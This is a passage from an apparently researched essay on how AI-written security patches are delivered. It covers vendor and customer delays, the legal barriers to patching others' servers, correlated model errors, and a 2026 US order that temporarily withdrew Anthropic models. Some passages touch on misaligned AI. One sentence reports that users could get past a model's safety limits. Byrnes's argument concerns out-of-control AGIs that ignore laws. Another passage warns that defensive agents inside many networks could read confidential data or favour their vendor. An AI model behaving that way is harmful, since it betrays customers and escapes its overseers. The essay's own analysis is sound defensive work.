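- If AI cuts the vendor's part to 2 days and customers stay as slow as they are, the total falls by 21%, to 45 days.
- If central delivery cuts the customers' part to 5 days and the vendor stays slow, the total falls by 67%, to 19 days.
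- If both happen, the total falls by 88%, to 7 days.

The second change helps even more than these numbers show, because attackers may not know about the flaw while the vendor is fixing it, but they can learn about it from the patch. If vendors wrote patches faster without delivering them faster, they would mostly give attackers more patches to study.

Technology companies tend to be optimistic about AI's long-term effect on software security. Writing for Google Cloud, deSouza (2026) argues in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that, after a risky transition, developers will eventually build AI into their normal work and produce code that is harder to attack than ever. Anthropic expects much the same. Both companies sell AI for this purpose, but the prediction is reasonable for new software from well-run vendors. For example, Chrome's automatic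 checks stopped more than 20 flaws from reaching users in May.

Slow institutions, however, run a lot of old software from vendors very unlike Google. An AI model may be able to write a patch for a program whose maker has gone out of business, but the update client will reject it without the maker's signature. Medical equipment with no update client can't receive such a patch automatically either. AI could help indirectly by making it cheaper for vendors to support old versions for longer. This could be one of its most valuable uses, because customers running unsupported versions otherwise get no patches, however fast the delivery is.

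Vendors and maintainers can be slow too, and central delivery exposes every customer to their delays. Exchange customers waited 39 days for the ProxyNotShell patch in 2022, and thousands of Anthropic's reports are now waiting for maintainers to deal with them. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, draws a similar lesson from recent flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on. It argues that releasing fixes is only the beginning and that shared software needs sustained investment.

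The law is another obstacle. A vendor can patch a customer's machine because the customer agreed to it, although Delta, a CrowdStrike customer, still accuses the company of trespass. In many countries, patching a stranger's server without permission may be a crime, however good the patch is. Governments can sometimes get permission from a court instead. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed attackers' back doors from hundreds of Exchange servers after the ProxyLogon attacks, with a court's approval but without asking the owners first. The FBI did not patch the servers, so the flaw remained.

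Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader version of this problem in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AGI would be an AI able to do nearly any intellectual work people can do. Byrnes doubts that well-controlled AGIs would be enough to protect the world from uncontrolled ones, partly because the people directing them would have to respect laws, property and public opinion, and an uncontrolled AGI would not. Late patching is a much smaller danger than the one Byrnes had in mind, but the same imbalance already exists there, since a defender's agent needs permission to enter a server that a criminal's agent can enter by breaking in.

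Critics of software monoculture would add that projects relying on the same AI model share its errors. AI models rate the severity of the flaws they find, and Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3%. If a widely used model exaggerates severity, hundreds of projects work on the wrong flaws first, whereas a maintainer who exaggerates affects only one project.

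Having one model check another helps less if both tend to miss the same errors. Suppose a model gets 5% of fixes wrong. If a second model catches 90% of those errors, 0.5% of all fixes are wrong and get through. If the second model is a copy of the first and catches only half, that rises to 2.5%. Google uses several different models to look for flaws, and it would make sense to use different models to write and review the fixes too. The human reviewer matters for the same reason, provided they have enough time to read the 536 fixes in the queue.

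Central AI defences also concentrate power. A company whose agents run inside thousands of networks could read confidential data, favour its own products or raise its prices once customers have let their own staff go. It would also decide whom to protect first. Anthropic made that decision when it chose about 50 partners for Glasswing, which gave those companies a head start over everyone else. Some selection is unavoidable, because a secret head start is useful only if few people have it, but small hospitals and water companies are unlikely to be among the first protected.

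### Nineteen days without the model

A government can also take a model away from its users. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", including those it employed (quoted in The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. It believed the government had acted after learning that users could get round Fable 5's safety limits.

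The shutdown affected some defenders more than others. Some early testers kept the older preview version of Mythos, including Cisco, a network company, and Dragos, which protects industrial equipment (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. After two weeks the US government let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" US firms again (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026). Anthropic restored both models on 1 July after agreeing to extra safeguards. It is unclear whether the gap led to any break-ins.

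Michael Aaron Cody, in the opinion piece *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), argues that the controls were hard to sustain because similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Defenders could therefore have switched to another model if they had prepared for it. Still, the government had some reason to worry, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. For the same reason, another withdrawal is most likely when AI-driven attacks are getting worse, which is also when defenders would most need the model.

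The harm from a model's withdrawal depends on how the defence uses it. Patches that AI has already written keep working, and developers can go back to writing new ones by hand, though much more slowly than Chrome's present rate. Existing filters also keep working, but they become less useful as attackers change their methods, and 19 days is a long time if new attacks appear within hours of each patch. An agent that runs a customer's defences would stop at once and might leave changes half-finished.

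A contract with a second AI company would help only if the customer has already tested that company's model. It would not help much if both companies are American and the next order covers both. A model with public weights, which the customer can download and run on its own computers, is harder to take away but may be less capable. The customer also needs people who can still do the essential work by hand. It could check whether it has them by switching the agent off for a day every few months.
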